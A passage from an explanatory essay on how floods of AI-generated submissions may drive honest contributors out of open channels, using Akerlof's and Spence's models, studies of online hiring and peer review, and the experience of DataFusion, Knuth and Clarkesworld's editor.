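# Adverse selection against honest contributors when AI-generated work overwhelms open submission channels

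## Open submission channels, adverse selection and four ways to lose a contributor

An open submission channel lets anyone send work to people who judge it. Fiction magazines, scientific journals, preprint servers (which post papers before peer review), question-and-answer sites and open-source software projects all depend on one. Generative AI has made it quick and easy to produce something that looks like a finished story, paper or piece of code, but judging its quality still takes an expert's time. One possible result is what economists call adverse selection, in which bad work drives out the people who do good work.

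Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, is one example of the mismatch. Outsiders propose changes to its code through pull requests, which a maintainer reads before merging. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours in September 2026. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the project, reviews changes much more slowly. One change began as more than 1,200 lines of code and tests and went through several revisions before the project merged it at 191 lines. The expert time or money needed to tell whether a submission is good is its verification cost. AI has so far reduced the time and money needed to write a submission far more than it has reduced the verification cost.

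### Who does the checking, and why strangers matter

Volunteers do much of the checking. Scholars review papers almost entirely without pay, and graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this work, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about double the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Few channels can recruit on that scale. A software project, for example, needs reviewers who understand its particular system. Sometimes only one person can do the checking. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years and insists on verifying them himself.

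The people who run a channel could avoid all this by taking work only from people they know, but they would lose a lot. Knuth's readers find mistakes in time for the next printing. Lamb (2026) explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he used to put new contributors first because his projects needed people to write code and because teaching them was an investment in the community. A project that stops admitting strangers also cuts off its supply of future maintainers.

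### The market for lemons

The standard account of how bad goods displace good ones is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which considers a used-car market where sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers do not. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) Good and bad cars therefore sell at one price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and so lowers the price.

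Akerlof's numerical example shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner but 1.5*x* to a buyer. Every car should change hands, because buyers value each one more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality 1 or less will sell, so the cars on offer average 0.5, and a buyer who understands this will pay at most 0.75. At that price, owners of cars better than 0.75 withdraw them, the average drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay at most about 0.56. In general, at a price *p* (up to 2) the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, always less than *p*. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So no car sells at any price. If buyers have enough money to buy every car, the lost gain averages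 half a unit per car.

Adverse selection occurs when judges cannot tell good work from bad, reward both alike, and so lose the contributors whose good work takes the most effort. In an open channel, the reward is whatever a contributor hopes to get, such as a careful reading, acceptance, credit or sometimes money. An honest contributor here is someone who has done the work a submission claims, has checked it and believes it is worth the reader's time, with or without AI. A junk submission is false, empty or unchecked, whoever or whatever wrote it. If editors skim both, the honest contributor does weeks of work for the average reward. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) applies this argument to AI, claiming that evaluators stop checking once it takes more effort than it is worth to them, and that the producers whose work takes the most effort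 then leave.

The analogy with Akerlof's car market is imperfect in three important ways. His buyers have no way to inspect a car, whereas an editor can check a manuscript given enough time, so the outcome depends on how much work checking takes and how much time the editor has. A car owner who declines to sell still has a good car, but a writer or programmer who expects no reward may never do the work. And Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while someone who forwards a model's output unread may not know what it is worth. Lamb thinks that most of the people flooding DataFusion have good intentions. Adverse selection can occur even without cheats if judges lack the time to tell good work from bad and good contributors have somewhere better to spend their time.

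### When visible effort stops carrying information

Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and professional licences as institutions that keep markets like the one for used cars going. Open channels had a simpler protection in the effort that a submission visibly took.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that effort of this kind can work as a signal, separating strong applicants from weak ones, only if it costs the strong ones less, where cost includes time and mental strain as well as money. Otherwise everyone sends the same signal. In Spence's example, a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more able worker is worth 2. A level *y* of education costs the less able *y* and the more able *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. If *y*\* is 1.5, a less able worker who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which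 is less than the wage of 1 without it. A more able worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so the education is worth getting. The employer's rule sorts workers correctly for any *y*\* between 1 and 2.

Suppose a tool cuts the cost of reaching 1.5 to 0.1 for everybody. Everyone gets the certificate, the employer discovers that it means nothing, and the wage settles at the average for the whole pool. If half the applicants are able, the average is 1.5, and the able workers do better than before because they no longer pay for the education. If only one in five is able, the average is 1.2, less than the 1.25 they used to keep. They break even when three quarters of the pool are less able. Losing a signal therefore harms good contributors only if the pool is also of low enough quality.

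Careful prose and correct form signalled quality, in roughly Spence's sense, because weak contributors found them harder to produce. Somebody who knew a field could write a competent survey of earlier work in days, while somebody who didn't would struggle to write one at all. In software, an outsider had to learn the code, the programming language and the project's procedures before sending anything, and Lamb took that effort as evidence of commitment. These filters were always rough. Even before AI, they penalised people writing in a second language and let polished nonsense through.

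Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that AI has weakened the filter in science, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 for word patterns that suggest AI assistance. They then measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which of the papers posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, followed the same pattern. This is a correlation, the detector misses authors who edit heavily, and the data end before reasoning models arrived. But later models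 write better, so fluent prose probably hasn't recovered its value as a signal.

Sag, a law professor who reads some 60 to 80 draft papers a year for two academic roundtables, writes in *The unwritten and the unread* that a new paper's contribution is harder to judge now that competent-sounding prose is easier to produce. The problem extends beyond scholarship. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan collects evidence on 50 kinds of communication, from grant proposals to insurance claims, that take less effort to send because of AI. His own grading shows that the quality of this evidence varies a lot.

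When evaluators lose one signal of quality, they rely more on others. Cui, Dias and Ye found in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) that after an AI tool for writing cover letters arrived on a freelancing site, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that journal editors may likewise rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. This is reasonable for editors, but it hurts unknown authors, who can improve a manuscript but can't quickly acquire a track record. Akerlof described a similar danger in hiring, where an employer who can't tell good applicants from bad may reject a whole group, including its good applicants.

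### AI-made does not mean worthless

Treating AI use itself as a sign of junk would, by late 2026, exclude a lot of good work. In medicine, it might exclude most of the literature, judging by the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 69,209 articles in health informatics. Those that a classifier marked as AI-assisted cited more references, and more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries. Over fixed periods after publication, they were not consistently cited more or less than the others. The sample includes only articles indexed in PubMed, so it provides little evidence about manuscripts that editors rejected, and citations are a weak measure of quality. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that AI assistance marks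 a paper as bad. Some of the extra submissions come from people for whom English used to be the obstacle. In line with the finding on first authors, Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers after they took up AI, depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

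AI-generated code has changed faster than AI-generated prose. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal software SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that the early AI fixes he saw patched symptoms and were not worth merging, but that over the last year the fixes have become roughly right. Lamb still sees plenty of AI-generated code submitted to DataFusion that is correct but solves the wrong problem, though he adds that human contributors often make the same mistakes.

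Knuth's experience shows most clearly that volume can close a channel even when most reports are true. According to Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, he described in a December 2026 lecture how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had solved a mathematical problem that had stumped him for weeks. By then, AI had also helped readers find errors in his books faster than he could read their reports. In Knuth (2026), *Moratorium*, he announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had posted updated lists of known errors. A random sample suggested that the vast majority of reports repeated errors that others had already sent in, and he did not complain that they were false.

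### Exit, crowding out, exclusion and substitution

An honest contributor can disappear from a channel, or from its results, in four ways.

Exit is the loss that Akerlof's argument predicts. The contributor stops submitting because the expected reward no longer covers the effort.

With crowding out, the contributor stays, but their work is delayed, misjudged or never read. Saffron (2025) points out in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that every incomplete pull request uses up attention that could have gone to one that was ready to merge. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a volunteer maintainer says that clean, tested patches from people who took the trouble to understand the code sit unreviewed because there is no time to review them properly. Volunteers were short of time before generative AI, so a backlog alone doesn't prove that junk submissions caused it.

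Exclusion happens when a gate meant to stop junk submissions bars or deters an honest contributor. A gate is any rule or test that a submission must pass before an expert reads it, such as a fee, a quota, an endorsement or an automated check. DataFusion now limits contributors without write access to three open pull requests at a time, so an outsider with four good patches has to hold one back. Knuth's moratorium is an extreme gate because it shuts out readers who have found new errors as well as those reporting known ones.

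In substitution, people leave because AI now meets the need the channel served. Students and hobbyists used to send patches to open-source projects partly to learn from the maintainers' comments. Lamb considers this way of learning much less valuable now, since AI tools teach well and overworked maintainers answer slowly. The project loses these newcomers even if it never receives a junk submission.

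Only exit is adverse selection in the strict sense. Good contributors leave because the channel rewards good and bad work alike, and their departure lowers the average for those who stay, which is how Akerlof's market unravels. Crowding out is congestion, and would occur even if every submission were excellent. Exclusion is a side effect of policies that the people who run the channel can reverse. Substitution may leave the departing contributor better off. In practice, one can turn into another. For example, an author whose work waits unread for a year may well give up, which turns crowding out into exit.

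The distinction matters because the losses need different remedies. Adding reviewers would relieve crowding out but do little about substitution, while a strict gate might prevent exit but cause exclusion. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the losses.

| Loss | Number of honest submissions | Past records of those who leave | Waiting times | Connection with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Falls while junk holds steady or grows | Good records; people with the highest costs go first | May not change | None needed |
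| Crowding out | Holds steady, at least at first | No particular group leaves | Lengthen, or readings become hastier | None needed |
| Exclusion | Falls when a gate takes effect | Whoever the gate affects, often newcomers with no record | Often shorten | Close: rejections trace back to the gate |
| Substitution | Falls even where junk is rare | People whose need AI now meets, such as learners | Often shorten | None needed |

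Total submissions, the figure that channels publish most readily, show very little about how many honest people are contributing. DataFusion's open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October, and the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. The number of honest newcomers could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Counting them means judging each submission, which nobody has time to do. It takes less work to follow people whose work the channel accepted before AI and see whether they keep submitting. That can show whether established contributors are leaving, but it misses capable newcomers who saw the queue and never submitted anything.

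Timing also makes it hard to tell exit from substitution. AI-generated junk and useful AI assistants spread together after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so a fall in submissions after that date fits both explanations equally well. Separating them requires a comparison, such as one between two subjects on the same site that AI answers questions about equally well, where only one has filled up with junk. If honest contributors leave both subjects at the same rate, junk probably didn't drive them out.

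## When skilled contributors stop submitting: the model and a test from online hiring

Cao extends Akerlof's argument to editors who can check a submission when checking is worth the time. The model has one condition for when editors check and another for when honest authors keep submitting. Cao divides producers by how much human learning went into their work, but the algebra works equally well if the division is between good and junk submissions.

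| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | What a good submission is worth | 100 |
| *L* | What a junk submission is worth | 0 |
| *c* | What a good submission costs its author | 40 |
| *k* | What one check costs (the verification cost) | 15 |
| *g* | How reliable a check is, from 0 (useless) to 1 (never wrong) | 1 |
| *λ* | The share of submissions that are good | 0.6 at first |
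| *p* | The pooled reward, which every author gets if nobody checks | 60 at first |

### When checking stops paying

A check is worth making if the editor expects to gain at least as much from it as it costs. For an editor who would otherwise throw the submission away, a simple version of the condition is:

*g* × *λ* × (*H* − *L*) ≥ *k*

In the main text, Cao leaves out *λ* and compares *g* × (*H* − *L*) with *k*. This is convenient for comparing fields such as law and medicine, but it hides the effect of a flood of junk. With the numbers in the table, it gives 100 ≥ 15 however much junk arrives, so editors would never stop checking. The fuller condition in Cao's appendix also depends on the share of good work.

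Suppose a channel receives 60 good submissions and 40 junk ones. Checking all 100 costs 1,500, or 25 for each good submission found. Each good submission is worth 100, and honest authors get that full amount for work that cost them 40. Now add 860 junk submissions. Checking all 960 costs 14,400, or 240 for each of the same 60 good submissions. Nobody would pay 240 to find something worth 100, so checking stops.

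Good and junk submissions then earn the same pooled reward, which follows the average quality of the pool:

*p* = *λH* + (1 − *λ*)*L*

Only one submission in sixteen is now good, so *p* is 6.25. In a market *p* would be a price, but in a channel that pays nothing it might be the expected value of a one-in-sixteen chance at an acceptance worth 100 to the author. Honest authors stay only if *p* ≥ *c*. Since *c* is 40, they leave, while people who put almost nothing into their submissions have little reason to stop.

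In this example, checking stops being worthwhile at just over 340 junk submissions, but the pooled reward drops below 40 at just over 90. Between those two numbers, honest authors stay only because somebody is checking. If tired editors give up at 200 junk submissions, the honest authors leave, even though checking was still worth the effort. Cao adds that editors may rationally stop checking sooner than is best for society, because they do the checking while other people bear many of the later losses, such as a shortage of trained experts.

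The damage is also hard to undo. Suppose the junk falls back to 40 submissions after all the honest authors have left. The pool now contains no good work, so editors have no reason to resume checking, and a single author who returned would get a pooled reward of about 2.4. For the channel to recover, either many honest authors have to return at once, or editors have to check for a while before checking is worth the effort.

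Cao argues that better AI makes the problem worse because its output becomes harder to tell from careful human work. That is right if the output only looks better, which lowers *g*. But if the output is actually better, *L* rises and so does the pooled reward. With 60 good submissions among 960, honest authors would break even once the other 900 were worth 36 each. Cao rules this out by assuming that *L* is always less than *c*, which is reasonable for fabricated references but less so for AI-written code that mostly works.

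### When editors can read only so much

The editors in this example could buy as many checks as they liked. Most real editors have limited time, so suppose instead that they can make only 100 checks and choose submissions at random. With 960 submissions, each has about a 10% chance of being read. An honest author can therefore expect a reward of about 10 for work that cost 40, and stops submitting. This happens even though every check is accurate and no junk submission earns anything.

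This exit starts as crowding out, so too many good submissions could also cause it. But if all 960 were good, honest authors would leave until about 250 remained, when each would have a 40% chance of being read and submitting would be just worth the effort. Junk doesn't thin out this way because it takes so little effort to submit that poor odds deter no one. Even after all 60 honest authors have left, the next one to submit has only an 11% chance of being read.

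### Who leaves first

So far, every honest author in the model has given up the same amount to submit. In practice the amount varies, and it includes whatever else the author could have done with the time. Authors with a paying client or an invitation to write elsewhere give up more when they spend an evening on an open channel, so they leave first.

Suppose that of the 60 honest authors, 20 have a cost of 20, 20 have a cost of 40, and 20 have a cost of 60. There are 85 junk submissions, and a check now costs 45, so checking isn't worthwhile. The pooled reward is 41.4, which is enough for two thirds of the honest authors, so a survey at this point would find most of them content to stay. But the authors with a cost of 60 leave, and the reward falls to 32. The authors with a cost of 40 then leave too, and the reward falls to 19, which is too low even for the authors with a cost of 20, so they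 also stop submitting.

The most skilled contributors leave first only if they tend to give up more by contributing. Skilled people have better alternatives, but they also need fewer hours to do the same work, so they may not. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated the relationship between skill and cost for programmers on a freelancing site. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, but the correlation was only 0.19. If the same is true of volunteers, the best contributors would be somewhat more likely to leave than the merely competent ones. If it isn't, there would be fewer honest contributors, but their average skill wouldn't fall.

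### What can prevent a collapse

Cao's model allows good work to disappear entirely, but Cao notes that reputation, subsidies, licensing and intrinsic motivation may keep some of it going. If an author's enjoyment offsets 35 of the work's cost of 40 in the example, the author needs an expected reward of only 5, so the pooled reward of 6.25 is enough. A flooded channel might therefore keep contributors who enjoy the work but lose those for whom it is one task among many.

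Penalties can also keep people checking their work. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs containing citations that AI had made up, and according to Cao, lawyers now check such briefs before filing them. Such sanctions shift the work of checking to the sender, but they work only if someone can identify and punish that sender. A magazine or software project can do little to a stranger beyond banning an account.

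Reputation is a more common defence, but it also has a drawback. In Kuhle's model in *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers can ignore a paper, check it or trust it without checking. An author's reputation is the probability that their paper is correct. In Kuhle's example, using a correct paper is worth 1 to the reader and using an incorrect one loses them 2. If a check takes time worth 0.2, readers ignore authors with a reputation below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same hours of attention, which makes the time spent on each check more valuable. When that time is worth 0.5, readers check only authors between 0.5 and 0.75. In the limit where writing takes no effort, the share of papers that anyone checks falls to zero, and readers trust every author with a reputation above two thirds and ignore the rest.

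So reputation protects established authors from the flood of submissions, but it disadvantages newcomers and lets established authors' errors through. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which 65% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its junior author, compared with 23% when it listed only the other author, a Nobel laureate. No one stops submitting in Kuhle's model, because every paper brings its author some private benefit, such as a longer publication list, even if no one reads it. Authors who face a larger burden and have no use for a longer list would presumably stop.

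Making checks easier is the remedy that also helps newcomers. With 60 good submissions among 960, a tool that cut the effort of a check from 15 to 6 would make checking worthwhile again, if the honest authors were still submitting. But writing is getting easier too. Kuhle finds that, with a fixed amount of attention, readers start reading less-known authors again only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Halving the time needed to referee a paper wouldn't help if AI had meanwhile cut the time needed to write one by three quarters.

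### Why reviewers may leave instead

Reviewers can leave too. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal in which researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how extensive and ambitious it is. Before anyone submits, the editor announces how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope. Researchers in this model want scrutiny because their work has value only to the extent that review establishes it.

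Scope helps the editor separate strong researchers from weak ones, much as education does in Spence's example. The editor offers a demanding option, which combines a broad project with a valuable review, and a modest option. Suppose the demanding option would bring a weak researcher an extra benefit of 8 but require extra effort equivalent to 10 on the same scale. The weak researcher chooses the modest option, but would switch to the demanding one if AI cut the extra effort to 2.

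The editor can respond by requiring at least four times as much extra scope, so that imitation again takes 8 or more units of effort, but reviewers then have to work through the extra material. Alternatively, the editor can make the demanding option less attractive by reviewing strong work less thoroughly than it deserves, or make the modest option more attractive by reviewing weak work more thoroughly. Both changes take reviewers' hours away from the work where those hours would establish the most. Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference between the two options eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget can supply.

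Even though the editor in the model always chooses the best available rule, beyond some level of technology a given number of reviewer hours establishes less knowledge as production gets easier, or at best the same amount. By that stage, the only remaining problem is weak researchers imitating strong ones. Any rule that deters them when imitation is easy would also have deterred them when it was hard. The editor could therefore have used the later rule earlier, and so did at least as well then.

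In Achim's model, reviewers then give less time, because their hours rise and fall with how much knowledge an average hour of reviewing verifies. The journal therefore verifies even less. The size of this further loss depends on how readily reviewers change their hours. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, a small loss of 3% at fixed hours becomes a loss of about 4% once reviewers cut back. This mechanism works with a fixed number of researchers, unlike the feedback cycle that Bergstrom and Gross describe, in which extra submissions make review less accurate and so attract more submissions.

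This result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that the editor cannot observe quality. If the editor could, making papers easier to produce would not reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to produce but not quicker to review. Better checking tools or better information about quality before review would raise both reviewer time and verified knowledge. Reviewers in the model care about how much their time contributes, but some real reviewers are motivated by duty, a wish to please an editor or early access to new work, and they may respond differently. The decline can also level off if the editor stops separating researchers and treats them all alike. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not where it lies, so we can't use it to determine whether journals have already passed it.

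In Achim's model, all authors keep submitting because they all gain from it, since AI eventually makes a project of any given scope almost free to produce for strong and weak researchers alike. Strong researchers lose scrutiny, however, which is a form of crowding out. In the worked example, good work still costs 40 after junk has become nearly free. Whether authors or reviewers leave first may therefore depend on how much AI cuts the cost of good work. It may cut most of the cost of a theoretical essay, but much less for a field study that needs a year of measurements.

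### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best-measured test of these ideas comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal, similar to a cover letter. The site records which applications employers open, whom they hire and how they rate the work.

Galdin and Silbert analyzed about 2.7 million applications for some 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. To measure how well a proposal responded to the job, they had a language model score it on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. They gave extra weight to tailoring, but gave no credit for it to proposals that applicants had copied from their own earlier ones. They measured effort as the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before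 ChatGPT.

Applicants who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones, and those who spent longer and got the job were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26.

| Galdin and Silbert's measures | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
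|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average applications an employer considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Chance that an application won the job (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Price cut equivalent to a more tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |

The last figure in the table covers only jobs posted from late March 2024, when employers had had time to adjust. By then, tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. The other rows resemble the example with a fixed number of checks. Employers considered a few more applications per job, but applications more than doubled, so the share they considered fell by about 14 percentage points.

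These comparisons can't isolate how losing the signal affected skilled workers, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productively people worked. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market before ChatGPT, following Spence. They estimated each worker's ability and costs from the data, then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

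Part of this comes from price competition, because employers rely more on price when proposals are uninformative, and abler workers tend to have higher costs. The most able workers with the highest costs lost 24% of their chances of being hired. But the most able workers with the lowest costs, who could compete on price, still lost 15%, because employers could no longer tell how good they were. Visible characteristics such as reputation, country and speed of response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were little help.

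The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation, and real employers on the site did not lose the signal completely. The estimates of ability also depend on the assumption that abler workers find effort easier. More importantly, the model assumes that every worker who comes across a job applies for it, so although it shows skilled workers losing work, it can't show whether they stop applying. The number of applicants in the data rose after ChatGPT's release, but that increase doesn't show whether the best of the earlier applicants stayed.

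Cui and colleagues studied the introduction of the site's AI writing tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The site released the tool without warning on 19 April, and only workers with certain paid memberships could use it. The study could therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If letters by workers with the tool improved by 5 points and letters by workers without it improved by 2, the estimated effect of the tool is 3 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

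The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the tool. That assumption is demanding because workers with access were far more active, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool appeared. Cui and colleagues assume that any difference in how GPT-4 affected the two groups had settled within a month. On that basis, access to the tool made letters more tailored by 0.16 standard deviations, and this result held under fairly large departures from the assumption. People who had previously written the least tailored letters improved most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5%, but that estimate was less robust.

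The 52% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks comes from a before-and-after comparison across the whole market, not from this design, so the spread of GPT-4 could account for part of it. Even before April, tailoring explained only a tiny part of who received a callback. Still, the fall began in the first month and lasted, and it was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site (51%) than among other employers (28%).

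One result resembles the pooled reward in Cao's model. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the writers who didn't use the tool were probably using ChatGPT instead. Others had presumably written their own letters, and employers still discounted them.

As employers shifted to work histories, the link between callbacks and an applicant's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The score's link with job offers did not change noticeably. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that freelancers completed, or wages. They suggest that work histories partly replaced the lost information.

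That may be true, but stable totals are weak evidence that skilled workers were unharmed. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled falls by less than one percentage point, because employers still hire someone, while the most able workers' chances of being hired fall by almost a fifth. An open channel could similarly publish as many papers or merge as many patches as before while losing some of its best contributors.

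### What carries over to unpaid channels

Employers' broad discounting of letters probably carries over to open submissions. An editor who has read hundreds of fluent but empty manuscripts will give everyone less credit for fluency, including an author who wrote without help. The limit on attention also carries over, probably more strongly. Employers have some reason to read a few more applications because a bad hire loses them money, but volunteers have less incentive to read more manuscripts, since doing so mostly takes up their free time.

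Employers' shift to track records is harder to transfer to other open channels. Freelancer.com displays reviews and past jobs next to each application, so employers can use those when letters become less informative. Reviewers at a journal that hides authors' names have nothing comparable. The site also limits how many applications a worker can send, from 6 a month on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that included the AI tool. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why the tool did not cause a large increase in applications. Many open channels have had no such limit.

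The simulated 19% should not carry over to open submission channels, because it depends partly on more skilled workers losing to cheaper ones, and most of these channels don't ask contributors to name a price.

The timing of the work also differs, which probably makes exit more likely in unpaid channels. A freelancer spends a minute or two on an application and does the job only after getting it. When the chance of success fell by more than half, each failed application still wasted very little time, and AI reduced that further. Someone who writes a story, finds a security flaw or runs an experiment has to do nearly all of the work before submitting. If the chance of a proper reading halves, a project that takes months may no longer be worth starting.

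Motives could make volunteers either more or less likely than freelancers to stop submitting. Freelancers apply to earn money, so those with no better source of income have a reason to keep applying when their odds worsen. Volunteers lose no income by stopping, but many contribute because they enjoy it or need the result themselves. A programmer who has already fixed a bug for personal use loses little by submitting the patch, even if it may sit unread for months.

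## Fiction magazines: Clarkesworld since 2023

Clarkesworld, an online science fiction and fantasy magazine, considers stories from anyone and pays 12 cents a word. On 20 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, its founder and editor, Neil Clarke, stopped taking submissions because of a flood of machine-written stories. He reopened submissions to everyone the following month. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports 14,805 submissions in 2025, and its figures give no sign that the magazine has lost honest writers on balance.

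### The closure

The magazine had dealt with plagiarists before. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023), a blog post from 15 February 2023, describes people who submitted other writers' stories, at first under a new name and later after running them through software that changed the wording. They were few and easy to spot. According to Fast Company Middle East (2023), which used Clarke's data, he banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarism or machine-written text before October 2022. The number rose to 50 in December and almost 120 in January, and Quartz reported that it passed 500 in February.

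When Clarke wrote the post, 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. Five days later, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he closed the form. In NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*, he says the magazine had by then received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. So 42% were machine-written. He told Kotaku (2023) that he could either spend all day banning people or close submissions and work on the legitimate stories.

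Honest writers were still submitting at about the usual rate before the closure. Clarkesworld typically received about 1,100 submissions a month, or 36 a day, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* (2023). The 700 legitimate stories arrived in just under 20 days, which is also about 36 a day. The first clear harm to these writers was the closure itself, which shut them all out for roughly three weeks.

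Clarke heard from other editors that the flood was much worse at well-known magazines that are always open than at those that pay less or open only for short periods. He attributes this to websites and video channels about making money from writing, which steer their followers towards magazines with high rates and no deadline. One of their lists included Clarkesworld. In Burke (2024), *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers*, he adds that the people behind the videos know the method doesn't work, and make their money from views and courses. Many senders probably didn't know how poor their odds were, which helps explain why the odds didn't discourage them.

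### Sorting the queue instead of blocking it

Clarke reopened submissions in mid-March 2023 with an automated check, which he programmed himself and shares with another magazine, Asimov's Science Fiction. He keeps its workings secret so that people can't evade it. As he explained in May 2025, the check moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, but it doesn't reject any. The magazine's first readers continue to read the other stories.

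If he is certain that a model wrote a story, or that the sender copied it, he bans the sender. If he is only 99% convinced, he rejects the story and flags the author, and the check takes that flag into account next time. He doesn't spend long on these cases because, in his view, none of the stories would have advanced anyway. When he thinks the check made a mistake, he returns the story to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these stories.

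An expert still reads every story, so flagging doesn't keep stories out as a fee or a quota could. A wrongly flagged author waits a few hours to a couple of weeks longer for an answer. The delay matters a little because authors must declare that no other publisher is considering the story, so they can't submit it elsewhere in the meantime. But Clarkesworld has no monthly limit on acceptances, so a delayed story doesn't lose its place to another.

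The check has since got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed it. It hasn't saved Clarke any time, and reading the suspicious queue has added a lot to his work. He accepts this because he wants new and lesser-known writers to have a chance. He says his data show no sign that wrongly flagged stories fare worse in the end, but he can count only the mistakes he notices. If he wrongly takes an honest story for AI and rejects it, he will record the rejection as correct.

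### Fees, known authors and detectors

Many literary magazines charge about $3 per submission, and Burke found that, as of 2024, they had mostly avoided the surge in AI-generated submissions. Clarke rejects fees because he thinks he would lose too many legitimate authors, and he expects scammers to pay with stolen credit cards. Science fiction writers also have a strong norm that money should flow towards the author, and he believes many would stop submitting even if he waived the fee for them.

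Clarkesworld accepts 0.35% of submissions, according to Chill Subs, a site that lists magazines for writers. The magazine pays $600 for a 5,000-word story, so an author with average chances can expect about $2.10 per submission, which is less than the usual submission fee. Jason Sanford, a journalist who covers the genre, told Burke that fees and postal-only submissions also exclude writers in developing countries, writers with low incomes and some disabled writers.

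Clarke opposes taking stories only from known authors because he believes short fiction needs new and international writers. He expected some editors to do it anyway. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes a similar shift among small publishers, and a series of closures with no reopening date.

Clarke considered commercial AI detectors too expensive for short fiction magazines and too likely to flag human writing or miss AI writing. He noted that one company sold both a detector and a tool for evading detection. Unlike those detectors, his own check uses traits of the file and of how the sender submitted it, as well as the writing, and he never relies on it for the final decision.

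He also predicted that any relief from limited submission periods would be short-lived, and he seems to have been right. Uncanny Magazine opened for two weeks in August and September 2025 and received 2,800 stories, about 200 a day. Its editor, Michael Damian Thomas, says in the magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* that most came from genuine writers but that AI was a big reason there were so many.

### Why a weak story takes little time to reject

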